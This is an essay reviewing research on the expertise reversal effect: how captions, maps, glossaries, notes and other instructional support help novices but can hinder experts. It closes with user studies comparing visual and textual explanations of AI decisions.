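
An abstract network lacks the familiar layout that makes a picture of a pump easy to read. In *Effects of content representation and readers' prior knowledge on the comprehension of hypertext*, Potelle and Rouet (2003) expected that such a network would not help novices. They gave 47 students a hypertext about social psychology with one of three guides to its contents: a hierarchical map, which divided broad topics into narrower ones; a network map, which linked related topics without putting any at the top; or an alphabetical list.

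Students who knew little social psychology recalled more of the content with the hierarchical map than with the network map (d = 0.84). They also recalled more with the alphabetical list than with the network (d = 0.60), though the list showed no relations between topics. Students who knew more recalled less with the hierarchy (d = −0.73) and the list (d = −0.53) than with the network. The 47 students were divided among six combinations of guide and prior knowledge, with an average of fewer than eight in each. Kalyuga notes that the differences among the more knowledgeable students were not significant, and the standard formula gives a confidence interval of about −1.8 to +0.3 for the −0.73 effect.

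A hierarchy is easier for a beginner because it has an obvious starting point and resembles a table of contents, which every student has used. Amadieu and colleagues (2009), in a later study of concept maps and prior knowledge, note that hierarchies are somewhat more linear than networks. In a network, readers have to find their own way, and those who know little are more likely to lose track of where they are. Calisir and Gurel (2003), in *Influence of text structure and prior knowledge of the learner*, also recommend hierarchical hypertext for people who don't know the subject, probably because it makes the organisation clear.

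A diagram can be unreadable because the reader doesn't know the notation or because the reader doesn't know the subject. The students in Sydney couldn't make much of the BPMN charts even though they knew as much about the business as the trained students did. Potelle and Rouet's novices, by contrast, may have understood that a line on the network map means "related" and still not known what the relation was. The experts in that study were students who knew more social psychology, and there is no reason to think they had more practice with network maps. They could probably use the map because they already knew the relations between many of the topics, so they could understand a line without an explanation.

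Lambiotte and Dansereau (1992) obtained nearly the opposite result with another kind of network. College students listened to recorded biology lectures while looking at a knowledge map (ideas shown as nodes connected by links), an outline, or a plain list of key terms. Both this study and Potelle and Rouet's compared a network with a list, so the results can be set side by side. The table reorders Kalyuga's figures so that a positive number always means the more structured format did better than the list.

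| Study and measure | Format compared with a list | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potelle and Rouet, content recall | Network map | −0.60 | +0.53 |
| Lambiotte and Dansereau, central ideas | Knowledge map | +0.61 | −0.85 |
| Lambiotte and Dansereau, details | Knowledge map | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Lambiotte and Dansereau, central ideas | Outline | +0.29 | −1.05 |
| Lambiotte and Dansereau, details | Outline | +0.19 | −0.53 |

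The signs in the second and third rows are all the reverse of those in the first, so experts don't simply do better with networks and novices with lists. The outline rows help to explain the reversal. An outline is very different from a network, yet the more knowledgeable students did at least as badly with it as with the map, so the nodes and links can't have been their problem. More likely, both aids imposed an organisation on students who already had one, while a bare list of terms left them free to use their own.

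The tasks also differed. Lambiotte and Dansereau's students heard a lecture that covered the material in order, so a novice could look at each part of the map as the lecturer reached it. Potelle and Rouet's readers had to use the map to decide what to open next. An expert could choose a sensible next topic by following the network's links, which an alphabetical list lacks. The links may have differed too. In Dansereau's knowledge maps, a label on each link usually names the relation, such as "part of" or "leads to", so a novice doesn't have to guess it.

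These explanations are plausible but remain guesses, because neither study varied the task or the labels. The samples are also small. Kalyuga lists 37 students at each level of knowledge in the biology study, apparently spread over all three aids, which would leave about a dozen per aid at each level. The subject can also matter, even with the same kind of map. In *Knowledge Maps and the Presentation of Related Information Domains*, Hall, Dansereau and Skaggs (1992) found that students learned more from knowledge maps than from ordinary text on one topic but not on another.

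## Competing explanations of why experts do worse with extra help

Lambiotte and Dansereau's more knowledgeable students may have done best with a bare list of terms because the other aids conflicted with how they already organised the material. The list may also have made them connect the terms themselves, which could have helped them remember, or the other aids may have bored them. These are examples of three general explanations of the expertise reversal effect, and each leads to different advice about what to do with a caption that an expert doesn't need.

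Text-only experiments are a good way to compare the explanations, because readers don't have to learn a notation or search a picture for the part that a sentence describes.

### Redundancy, active processing and motivation

Kalyuga and Sweller favour the redundancy account, in which experts use up working memory checking unneeded text against what they already know. If they are right, the text harms experts' performance only when they process it.

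The active-processing account comes from Danielle McNamara and colleagues, who study reading. They distinguish between two things a reader builds from a text. The textbase is a record of the ideas the text states and the relations between them. The situation model combines those ideas with the reader's own knowledge, and readers rely on it to solve a new problem or draw a conclusion the text leaves unstated. Explicit links between sentences make the textbase easier to build. But when a link is missing, a knowledgeable reader has to supply it from memory, which connects the new material to what the reader already knows.

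Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, used such gaps in synopses of *Star Trek* episodes. The sparse versions refer to one character as Geordi, LaForge and the chief engineer without explaining that these are the same person. A fan makes the connection from memory and may recall other things about the character too. Someone new to the series may think there are three people. The fuller versions give names and roles, which helps the newcomer but means the fan doesn't have to remember them. If McNamara is right, experts learn less from the fuller text because they have too little to work out for themselves.

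The motivational account is less developed. Kalyuga mentions that unnecessary load may also discourage learners and so make the reversal larger, which treats lost motivation as a result of overload. Lost motivation could also be a separate cause, if readers stop trying when they keep seeing explanations of things they already know. Kalyuga defines cognitive load as the demand a task makes on someone fully committed to it, and treats the effort a person actually invests separately. So a bored expert could learn little from a caption even if it barely strains working memory.

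### Texts with gaps

In 1996 McNamara and colleagues gave students biology texts with or without added links. According to Long and colleagues, McNamara's group made such revisions by replacing pronouns with nouns, tying new concepts to familiar ones, and adding headings and sentences that connected each paragraph to the topic. Kalyuga's review reports that on questions that required solving problems or drawing inferences, students who knew little did better with the fuller text, while students who knew more did better with the sparse one. Both groups did better with the fuller text on questions that covered only what the text stated.

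The redundancy account does not easily explain that last result. If the added sentences had overloaded the knowledgeable students, they should have had trouble with stated facts as well as with inferences. McNamara's distinction explains the difference, because added links improve the textbase but remove some of the work readers do to build a situation model. A defender of redundancy could reply that the fuller text may have stated the facts clearly enough to outweigh the extra load of reading it. The original paper gave too little data for Kalyuga to calculate effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large either effect was.

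Later results are less consistent. Long and colleagues list three patterns that McNamara's group found on measures of the situation model. Sometimes the links made no difference, and sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with the sparse text while less knowledgeable readers did equally well with both. The third pattern, a full crossover, appeared in the 1996 biology study, but so did some of the results that showed no difference. Long and colleagues conclude that the data don't clearly support the claim that readers learn more from texts with gaps.

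Their own experiments measured memory. In the first, 108 students read six *Star Trek* synopses and then picked out sentences they had read. For each one, they reported whether they remembered details of reading it or simply knew that they had. Long and colleagues expected fans to have more vivid memories after the sparse versions, because filling a gap would connect a sentence to other things they knew. Knowledge and added links did interact in their effect on vivid recollection, while a second experiment found no such interaction for familiarity. This suggests that the links affect the situation model specifically. The sparse and full versions averaged 350 and 384 words, so the amount of reading differed little. But a fan may remember a sentence vividly without understanding the story any better.

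Reading skill also seems to matter. O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) gave 143 college students a text with many links or few. Among the students who knew the subject, only the less skilled readers did better with the sparse text, while the skilled readers did better with the fuller one. That makes sense if skilled readers look for connections whether or not a text forces them to. It is harder to explain by redundancy, because the added links repeated things that the skilled readers knew too. (They may have been better at skipping what they didn't need.)

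However, the reversal in this study appeared only on questions that students could answer from the text. In the 1996 study, it appeared on the inference questions, while the fuller text helped everyone answer questions about stated facts. If active processing can explain a reversal on either kind of question, neither result strictly tests that explanation.

Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010) provide more direct evidence in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*. They found that how well readers explained a text to themselves was more closely correlated with comprehension when the text lacked links between sentences, even after allowing for prior knowledge. So what readers get from a sparse text seems to depend more on what they do with it. This is a correlation, though, and people who explain well may differ in other ways too.

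A much larger experiment by McCarthy, Steinberg, McNamara, O'Reilly and colleagues (2020), reported in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, found no reversal. They tested 511 high-school students on ecosystems or women's suffrage, randomly assigning them texts with more or fewer links. On ecosystems, students averaged 15.2 out of 33 with more links and 15.0 with fewer. On suffrage, they averaged 11.2 and 11.4. The effect of the links didn't depend significantly on how much students knew about either subject.

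McCarthy and colleagues suggest that they may have changed parts of the texts that the questions didn't ask about. The test also guided students through a sequence of tasks, which may have partly made up for the missing links. But if a gap helps only when it falls in the right place and nothing else on the page guides the reader, designers would find it hard to use gaps deliberately.

### Definitions above the word or at the end

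Taking links out of a text changes its content. Yeung, Jin and Sweller (1998) avoided this problem by moving definitions instead of removing them. They compared fifth-grade pupils with university students, and also ran two experiments on eighth-grade students with weaker and stronger knowledge. Yeung (1999) repeated the comparison between school and university students. Kalyuga's review gives the effect sizes below, where a positive number means that definitions placed above the words worked better than a glossary at the end.

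| Experiments | Less knowledgeable readers | d (number) | More knowledgeable readers | d (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, first pair | Fifth grade | +0.30 (48) | University | −0.53 (28) |
| 1998, second pair | Eighth grade, remedial English classes | +0.13 (56) | Eighth grade, stronger students | −0.53 (57) |
| 1999 | Secondary school | +1.08 (84) | University | −0.79 (17) |

The students in the second pair were all in the same school year, so age can't explain the difference. Kalyuga reports that the weaker students benefited from having the definitions close by, but the effect was tiny (0.13). If the two formats had equal numbers of students, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.7. The harm to the stronger students is better supported, with an interval from about −1.1 to just below zero.

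These experiments favour the redundancy account. Both formats contain the same definitions, so neither has the kind of missing links that McNamara's group studied. The active-processing account isn't entirely ruled out, since a student with a glossary may guess a word's meaning from the sentence before, or instead of, turning to the back. Kalyuga adds that the time students spent on the definitions supports the load explanation. Time is harder to misreport than effort, but it shows where students' attention went, not how much strain this caused.

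### Does sparse text take more effort?

Kalyuga's main argument against McNamara's interpretation is that experts rated the minimal format as less demanding in the wiring-diagram study and in the experiments by Yeung and colleagues. Filling gaps takes effort, so if McNamara were right, they should have rated it as more demanding. Kalyuga therefore suggests that McNamara's biology result could be another case of expertise reversal caused by redundancy.

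However, these ratings came from different people reading different material, and Kalyuga cites none from McNamara's students. A trained apprentice looking at a bare wiring diagram may have had no gaps to fill. If so, a low rating is weak evidence about readers who did have gaps.

Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009), in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, collected difficulty ratings and test scores from the same readers, and asked the experts what they had been thinking. The text was Othello's 22-line speech in which he deliberates over killing his wife Desdemona. Half the readers saw the speech alone, and the other half saw it with a modern English version directly beneath each line, in a layout that discouraged skipping. The novices were 20 Sydney school students who didn't know the play. The experts were 22 actors, directors, teachers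 and academics who were working with *Othello* or had just done so. Everyone had seven minutes to read, and rated the difficulty before answering any questions.

| Average | Students, with notes | Students, speech alone | Experts, with notes | Experts, speech alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1 to 9) | 3.70 | 5.40 | 6.55 | 1.73 |
| Questions on details (out of 10) | 5.50 | 3.20 | 6.00 | 8.36 |
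| Questions on the whole speech (out of 12) | 5.40 | 3.40 | 4.91 | 9.55 |

This is a full reversal on both kinds of question. The notes hurt the experts even on details they could find in a line or two, whereas McNamara's knowledgeable students had gained from the fuller text on stated facts. Seven of the eleven experts with notes also described comparing them with their own understanding, which is the cross-checking that Kalyuga had proposed. One recalled wondering, "Is that my reading of that line?", and still having the question in mind when they started the next line.

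All eleven experts who read only the speech described analysing it, for example by decoding its metaphors. Six imagined the scene or Othello's voice, and six thought of related texts or performances they had seen. This is active processing, yet the group's average difficulty rating was 1.73. The experts rated how difficult the text was, and people can think hard about something without finding it difficult. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a reader was passive, so Kalyuga's argument from effort fails.

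Cognitive load theory does not depend on this argument. Its proponents distinguish extraneous load from germane load, the effort that goes into useful thinking, and a single rating can't separate the two. Experts who read the speech alone may have put less effort into checking and more into analysis, with less effort overall. Kalyuga's review also includes evidence that demanding activities can suit experts. Cooper and colleagues asked students either to study worked spreadsheet procedures or to imagine carrying them out. Beginners learned more by studying (d = 0.99, 22 students), while students with more knowledge learned more by imagining (d = −1.24, 20 students).

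Both sides can accept that experts learn by doing something with the material, but they disagree about whether extra text interferes with that activity or makes it unnecessary. The experts reported being interrupted, which suggests interference, at least when the text appears under every line.

Oksa and colleagues also argue against the active-processing account on the grounds that a text full of gaps for a novice may be perfectly coherent for an expert. An actor who knows the speech by heart, for example, has no gaps to fill. This argument is persuasive for actors, but McNamara's more knowledgeable students were still students, and they may well have found gaps in the text that they could fill with some effort.

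The ratings are also odd. Experts with notes gave the speech a higher difficulty score than students who read it without help. People use rating scales differently, but it is hard to believe that professionals who had just been working on the play found the speech harder to understand than teenagers who had never read the play. Some of the experts were probably rating the layout or their annoyance with it.

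The test scores also cast doubt on overloaded working memory as an explanation. Before reading, the experts averaged 7.36 out of 8 on a quiz about the play, and the students averaged 2.20. Yet on questions about the whole speech, including one that asked for signs of Othello's love for Desdemona, the experts with notes scored slightly below the students with notes. Seven minutes of overload might have kept the experts from noticing anything new in the speech, but it could hardly have made them forget what they already knew about it.

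### Boredom and frustration

Lost motivation could account for some of that shortfall. Experts who received notes often called them distracting or frustrating, and two complained that they reduced Shakespeare's many possible meanings to one. Irritated actors may give researchers shorter answers. Oksa and colleagues interpret the frustration as a sign of extraneous load, but they report no separate measure of motivation, so their results can't show whether the load or the loss of motivation came first. One expert, however, said the notes had made a step in Othello's reasoning clearer.

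Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The expertise reversal effect*, directly compared cognitive load and motivation as explanations. They recruited 104 students who said they had no experience of gradient descent, a mathematical method for finding the best value of something. They randomly assigned some of the students to receive instruction first, which made them relative experts. Some students in each group then saw animations with explanatory text, and others saw the animations alone. Because the assignment to instruction was random, differences in ability or interest are unlikely to explain the results.

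Novices scored higher with the text and experts without it, both on recall and on applying what they had learned to new problems. Rey and Buchwald concluded that differences in cognitive load could explain the reversal, but differences in overall motivation could not. However, students' expectation of success, which is one part of motivation, partly overlapped with a measure of load. A confusing page might make students doubt themselves, as Kalyuga's remark about discouragement implies, or students who expect to fail might report a higher load.

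This is good evidence that a reversal can occur without a general loss of motivation, but it is weaker evidence about Oksa's experts. Students who spent about half an hour on an unfamiliar algorithm had little reason to resent an explanation of it, whereas someone who has performed *Othello* for years may feel insulted by a line-by-line translation.

### What to do with the caption

If redundancy is the cause, a designer can keep the motor circuit's caption as long as the electrician can hide it, because readers don't have to check text that stays hidden. The glossary experiments provide some support for this, since stronger students did better when the definitions were separate from the main text. But Yeung and colleagues only compared two places for the definitions, so we can't tell whether readers would have done better still with no definitions at all.

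If experts do worse because extra help reduces active processing, even an optional caption may hinder learning. An electrician who wonders why the new time-delay relays make two older safety contacts unnecessary may open the caption immediately instead of working out the answer. But someone who has to repair the motor this afternoon needs the fact, and the 1996 study suggests that fuller text conveys stated facts better to knowledgeable readers too. Leaving something out makes sense only when the designer wants the reader to reason about the circuit and is fairly sure that the reader can, because a reader who fills a gap wrongly may not notice.

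If frustration is why experts do worse, the remedy would be different. Experts are less likely to resent a caption they chose to open. They might also welcome a caption written for experts, such as a note on an unusual feature of this circuit, even though a description of the holding contact would annoy them. Some of Oksa's experts objected that the notes were too simple, so removing the notes may not have been the only way to satisfy them.

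An experiment could separate redundancy from active processing by randomly assigning experts to have the same text always visible, available on request, or absent. If redundancy is the whole explanation, experts who can request the text should do about as well as those who have none. If they do worse because they open it before thinking, McNamara's account gains support. Making a caption available only after the reader has tried to interpret the diagram would be reasonable on either account, though it would frustrate readers who need the answer immediately.

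## How large the reversal is and when it fails to appear

Hiding a caption from electricians takes a designer extra work, so it helps to know how much the caption would hinder them. The wiring-diagram and Shakespeare experiments had too few participants to give a precise answer. In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis, which averages the results of earlier studies. They found 60 relevant studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning & the Brain.

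### The average over many kinds of teaching

Students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support (d = 0.505), while those with more prior knowledge learned more with little support (d = −0.428). On a test marked out of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, extra support would raise a beginner's score by about 2.0 points and lower an expert's by about 1.7. A randomly chosen beginner with more support would outscore one with less about 64 times in 100. The same calculation for the fault-finding test in the wiring-diagram study gave 91 times in 100.

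These averages cover many ways of guiding students, of which a caption on a diagram is only one. Kalyuga's 2007 review already included worked examples, restricted hypertext menus and lessons that teach the parts of a topic separately before combining them. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that reversals occur across teaching methods, but we can't use it to predict how a particular caption will affect learning.

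For diagrams with text, *Evidence-based teaching*, a review of cognitive load theory for medical educators, cites a meta-analysis in which integrated formats improved learning by an average of 0.63, on a scale almost identical to d. This is the benefit of moving text next to the picture, not of having text at all. According to the review, most of the support for the theory's predictions comes from learners with little prior knowledge.

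Tetzlaff and colleagues found the strongest reversals in higher education and weaker ones in languages and the humanities. They found few studies of primary-school pupils. Yeung's glossaries and Oksa's Shakespeare notes fall within languages and the humanities, so their results may be unusually clear for those subjects. Some experiments suggest the opposite pattern. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes findings on expertise reversal as contradictory and cites a study in which worked examples were particularly good at teaching mathematical argument to students who already knew more.

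As Learning & the Brain points out, prior knowledge and support both vary by degree. If the benefit of extra support falls steadily from the average low-knowledge reader to the average high-knowledge reader, it reaches zero about halfway, where readers would do equally well with either format. But a "high-knowledge" student in one study could be a "low-knowledge" student in another, so designers can't look up where that halfway point is.

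### Why the early effects were larger

The table compares the first diagram experiments with two broader summaries. The fourth row shows the median of the 48 comparisons for which Kalyuga reports effect sizes for both groups.

| Source | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams, fault-finding | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Wiring diagrams, operation and troubleshooting | +1.67 | −0.44 |
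| Cutting-speed charts | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Kalyuga's review, median | +0.77 | −0.46 |
| Tetzlaff and colleagues, average | +0.51 | −0.43 |

The benefits to novices in early studies were two to four times the average that Tetzlaff and colleagues found in 2025. The harm to experts was closer to the 2025 average, and Kalyuga's 2007 median for experts was almost the same.

Small samples probably explain part of the difference. With 17 novices split between two groups, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds about one standard deviation. If the true effect were 0.5, such a study would detect it about one time in six, and the measured effect would then be at least twice the real one. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large in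 small trials as in large ones, and roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests. Halving the early figures for novices would give between 0.6 and 0.95, much closer to the later average.

Even in large studies, visual aids can make little difference. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* (Skau, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Hoogland of mathematics problems with and without visual aids. Among 31,000 participants aged 10 to 20, the visual aids improved results by only 0.09.

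But small samples should also inflate the harm to experts, and that figure shrank much less. The benefit to novices may have been so large because the novices without the text had only a wiring diagram that they couldn't read. They learned very little from it, so almost any explanation would have seemed effective by comparison. In many other studies, the novices with less support could still learn from something, such as practice problems. Because Kalyuga ordered the formats to make the novices' effects positive, chance differences also count as benefits, which raises the novices' median a little.

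If this is right, the early evidence that leaving out a needed caption harms learning more than including an unneeded one applies mainly to diagrams that novices can't read without a caption. Across teaching methods in general, leaving out needed help and giving unneeded help do about the same harm.

Narrow training may also have made the early reversals larger. Kalyuga and colleagues spent weeks teaching trainees one class of circuits and then gave them text about that class, so the text repeated nearly everything they had learned. Few captions repeat so much of what a working professional already knows. An electrician may know how the holding contact works, for example, and still learn something from a sentence about the fan it controls.

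Median splits probably make the reversal look smaller. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues examine this common practice in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. Suppose the median on a pretest is 11 out of 20. A student who scored 12 is grouped with students who scored 20 and separated from those who scored 10, who know almost as much. Mixing students in this way tends to hide a reversal. The wiring-diagram study created its experts by training, so median splits can't explain its large effects, but they may have lowered the later averages. A reversal can still appear despite a median split. Kalyuga and Sweller divided high-school students at the median in a geometry experiment, and worked examples helped the lower half (d = 1.20, 21 students) but not the upper half (d = −0.36, 21 students).

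### When the material is hard for everyone

In Kalyuga's table, experts were harmed most by the icons in the gas simulation (−1.39, against +1.60 for novices), which Lee and colleagues describe in *Optimizing cognitive load for learning from computer-based science simulations* (2006). Both groups had more than 60 students, so the harm is unlikely to be due to chance. If equal numbers of students used each format, the 95% interval for the harm runs from about −1.9 to −0.8.

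The experiment had 257 middle-school students, but these figures come only from the simpler version of the material. Lee and colleagues varied complexity by splitting the simulation across two screens or putting it all on one. The harm disappeared when students had to consider temperature, pressure and volume together instead of two at a time.

The physics may explain this. At a constant temperature, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. A student who knows that rule can apply it to two numbers, and a picture of a weight adds nothing. If the temperature rises while the volume shrinks, both changes raise the pressure, and the student has to combine their effects. Even a knowledgeable student may then have little working memory to spare, so an icon that shows at a glance which number is the temperature becomes useful again.

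Very simple material should also produce little or no reversal. Kalyuga tabulates two experiments by Leahy and Sweller in which learners either studied instructions or imagined carrying them out. In the first, the effects were +0.38 for novices and −0.37 for experts when few elements interacted, and +0.71 and −0.80 when many did. In the second, the effects grew with complexity from +0.55 and −0.45 to +0.97 and −0.79. Harder material made the reversal larger in these experiments but removed it in the gas simulation. A full reversal may need material that is demanding for novices but still comfortable for experts.

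This limit matters for any large diagram, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Four parts of a motor circuit can form 6 pairs, but 40 parts can form 780. Most of those pairs don't interact, and an electrician recognises many groups of parts as single units. Even so, someone who needs no help with a small circuit could be close to a novice when facing a drawing of a whole plant. A designer who removes all explanations because the readers are professionals might remove some that they need.

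However, dividing a large diagram may work better than adding sentences to it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, spreading the gas simulation over two screens improved learning on its own, especially for students who knew less. The simulation doesn't show that large diagrams need more sentences, because an icon takes up little space and is quick to read, while forty captions would give the reader forty more things to look at.

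The follow-up studies also make −1.39 look extreme. In *Expertise reversal for iconic representations in science visualizations*, Plass and Homer (2009) gave 186 middle- and high-school students narrated lessons on two chemistry topics. In the gas-law lesson, icons helped all the middle-school students, even those with more knowledge, the kind of students icons had hurt three years earlier. Icons also helped high-school students who knew little, but not those who knew more. Plass and Homer conclude that age matters as well as knowledge. *Design factors for effective science simulations* (2009) reports two more experiments on icons, with 80 high-school students under low cognitive load and 91 under high load. Icons again helped most when students knew little, which is at most a partial reversal.

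### Partial and missing reversals

Partial reversals are common but harder to interpret than full ones. If experts already answer nearly every question correctly, no format can raise their scores much, and the benefit of added text will seem to disappear even if none of the text is redundant for them. *Beyond Linear Regression* lists such ceiling effects, along with overly small samples, among the possible reasons research on matching teaching to students has produced few findings and doubtful replications. A ceiling can create the appearance of a partial reversal, but it can't produce a full one, in which experts do worse with text than without it.

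Tian, Liu and colleagues, in *Less Knowledge, Better Experience* (2025), found a partial reversal with drawings. They divided 144 college students by prior knowledge and gave them a spoken explanation with one of three visuals: a diagram the instructor drew by hand, an animated PowerPoint diagram, or a finished static diagram. Students who knew less remembered most with the hand-drawn version. Those who knew more did about equally well with all three.

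Each combination of format and knowledge had about 24 students. With groups that small, a difference must reach nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so the study would usually miss harm of the average size that Tetzlaff and colleagues found. Students' emotional experience explained part of the benefit of the hand-drawn diagrams. Beginners may simply find it more pleasant to watch someone draw, which has little to do with how many elements the diagram contains.

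In *Rethinking pre-training* (2025), Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues predicted that unneeded help would increase extraneous load for more knowledgeable students, but found that it fell. They gave 136 graduate students at a Russian university a concept map and a glossary on cognitive load theory to study for about seven minutes. The students rated their cognitive load, spent about half an hour on six short problems with the map and glossary still available, and rated the load again. On a scale from 0 to 9, extraneous load fell from 5.4 to 4.2 among students who knew less and from 4.6 to 3.5 among those who knew more.

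This result is weaker than it looks because every student received the map and glossary, so nobody knows how much load the problems would have caused without them. The ratings also compare two different activities, reading a map and solving problems, and the second may have been less confusing. On average, the students answered 6.3 of the 8 questions on the knowledge test correctly, and nearly three-quarters of them counted as more knowledgeable. Those students could also ignore the map while they worked. *Exploring the pretraining effect in learning classical Chinese reading skills* mentions an earlier study by Pollock and colleagues in electrical engineering that compared different preparations. In Kalyuga's table, starting with the separate elements raised novices' scores on a practical test by 0.71 and made almost no difference to more experienced learners (−0.16).

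The largest study of captions and expertise, *Aesthetics and Astronomy* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2010), recruited 8,866 people through websites such as NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day. It compared 1,376 novices, who rated their own knowledge of astronomy at 1 or 2 out of 10, with 478 experts, who chose 9 or 10. Participants saw a picture of the Whirlpool Galaxy alone, with its original short caption, with a longer narrative, or with much the same narrative under headings such as "Why does this look like a whirlpool?" They rated how well they understood the picture and how much the text had helped.

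| Text | Novices: felt understanding | Novices: helpfulness | Experts: felt understanding | Experts: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | – | 8.4 | – |
| Original caption | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Narrative | 5.7 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| Question headings | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that shorter, more technical explanations are effective for experts, but the ratings show only that experts found the short caption about as helpful as the others. Experts felt they understood the picture slightly better with the longer texts, so there is no sign here that the longer texts harmed them.

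One reason may be that the experts could skip what they didn't need. Novices spent 20 seconds longer on the page for another picture, of the remains of an exploded star, when it came with a 95-word text, which is about the time it takes to read the text. Experts spent only 8 seconds longer, so they either read very fast or skipped part of it. The text raised the share of novices who could identify the object from 61% to 89%, but 95% of experts could do so without it, so they had almost no room to improve. Volunteers looking at pictures online also have less reason to study every sentence than trainees who expect a test.

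### Learning, speed and preference

The astronomy ratings measured how well people felt they understood, not how much they learned. The survey tested knowledge more directly with a picture of jets of gas on the Sun. A longer text kept people on the page for about 16 seconds more but didn't improve their scores on ten true-or-false statements. Circles drawn to scale on the picture raised scores by at most about 0.4 of a point. Neither effect depended significantly on expertise.

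A high test score after a lesson can reflect what someone knew before it. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, combined 8,776 effect sizes to separate prior knowledge from learning. Knowledge before a lesson predicted knowledge afterwards fairly well (a correlation of 0.53), but it hardly predicted how much of the remaining material people learned (−0.06). The second correlation varied so much that in a new study it could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.69 to +0.62. So experts' high scores with a caption don't show that the caption suits them. Testing that requires a comparison with similar experts who didn't have it.

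A format can also help readers on one measure while making them do worse on another. Song, Healey and colleagues (2023), in *Experts prefer text but videos help novices*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts instructions for a chemistry procedure. Half of each group had text with pop-up definitions, and the other half had the same text with images, animations and a video. The readers could look back at the instructions during the quiz. Times in the table are reading time plus quiz time.

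| Readers | Version | Reading (s) | Quiz (s) | Total (s) | Quiz score | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Text | 214 | 299 | 513 | 6.9 | 64 |
| Novices | With media | 320 | 150 | 470 | 8.7 | 83 |
| Experts | Text | 175 | 165 | 340 | 8.6 | 76 |
| Experts | With media | 251 | 188 | 439 | 8.8 | 88 |

Novices with the media took longer to read, but they saved even more time on the quiz and scored higher. Experts scored about the same with either version, so there was no reversal in learning. There may have been a reversal in speed, since experts with the media took about 100 seconds (29%) longer in total. With twelve people in each group, the differences between the two expert groups were not significant, but that much extra time would matter to an expert at work.

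The experts' preference is less clear than the paper's title implies. They rated the media version as more usable than the text version, though again not significantly. The evidence that they preferred text comes largely from interviews with four of them and from the finding that only half of those who had the video watched any of it. These results are compatible, because an expert can find a page usable and still ignore most of it.

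Skau and colleagues found a similar split between accuracy and speed in 81 nine-year-olds. The children scored the same on arithmetic problems with irrelevant pictures as on problems with text alone, but they took longer. Pictures that belonged to the problem, such as flowers to be added up, made them slower and less accurate, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

Some studies combine such measures into one score, which can hide what changed. In *Drawing and Soccer Tactical Memorization*, Tlili, Ben Mahfoudh and Zoudji (2026) showed 57 elite soccer players and 54 novices a six-pass attack. A coach gave the same explanation either while drawing a diagram of the attack or while standing beside a finished one. The elite players had played for 12.5 years on average, so they were much more expert than trainees after a few weeks of practice.

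Overall, neither the diagram the coach drew live nor the finished diagram was better. A reversal appeared only when Tlili and colleagues also considered visuospatial ability, a person's skill at picturing and mentally moving shapes. Novices with high ability did better with the live drawing, and experts with low ability did better with the finished diagram. Novices with low ability and experts with high ability did about equally well with both. The evidence for this three-way pattern is modest (p = 0.04).

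This analysis measured "learning efficiency", which is a player's recall accuracy minus mental effort and the time taken to reconstruct the play, with all three put on a common scale. An expert could therefore score higher with the finished diagram by remembering more, finding the task easier or finishing sooner. A coach who only cares whether players remember the attack in a match would need to see the recall scores separately.

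## User studies of visual and textual explanations of AI systems

When a bank's AI model rejects a loan application, the bank can explain the decision with a bar chart of how much income, debt and age counted, or with a few sentences. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such decisions understandable, have compared these formats in user studies. None of the studies described here reports a full reversal, but few could have found one, because most either didn't compare novices with experts or only asked people how well they thought they understood.

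### Preferring pictures, understanding text

In 2021 Maxwell Szymanski, Martijn Millecamp and Katrien Verbert gave lay and expert users visual, textual and combined explanations of an AI system. Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues report in *Visual or Textual* (2026) that lay users preferred the visual explanations but performed better with text. Combining the formats improved correct understanding, especially for lay users. Similarly, the untrained students who read BPMN charts gained little from them until they had read the text. Later papers that describe the 2021 experiment don't mention experts doing better with the visual explanations than with text.

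Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, found a similar gap between preference and performance, but among experts. They showed 66 people a book recommendation with three explanations. The first was a sentence naming similar books the person had chosen. The second was a graph of books, coloured by characteristics such as genre, with links between books that shared readers. The third was a chart made with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI put 11 in a non-expert group, 32 in a middle group and 23 in an expert group.

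The graph was the most popular format, and 29 people ranked it first. But participants scored higher on a measure of "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the graph (p = .046), and so did the experts alone (p = .022). Experts also found the sentence more usable. Many designers would expect the opposite. For instance, *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that graphs suit people who know about AI and text suits people who don't. Experts whom Delarue and colleagues interviewed before their experiment had also said there was no need to turn the graph into words.

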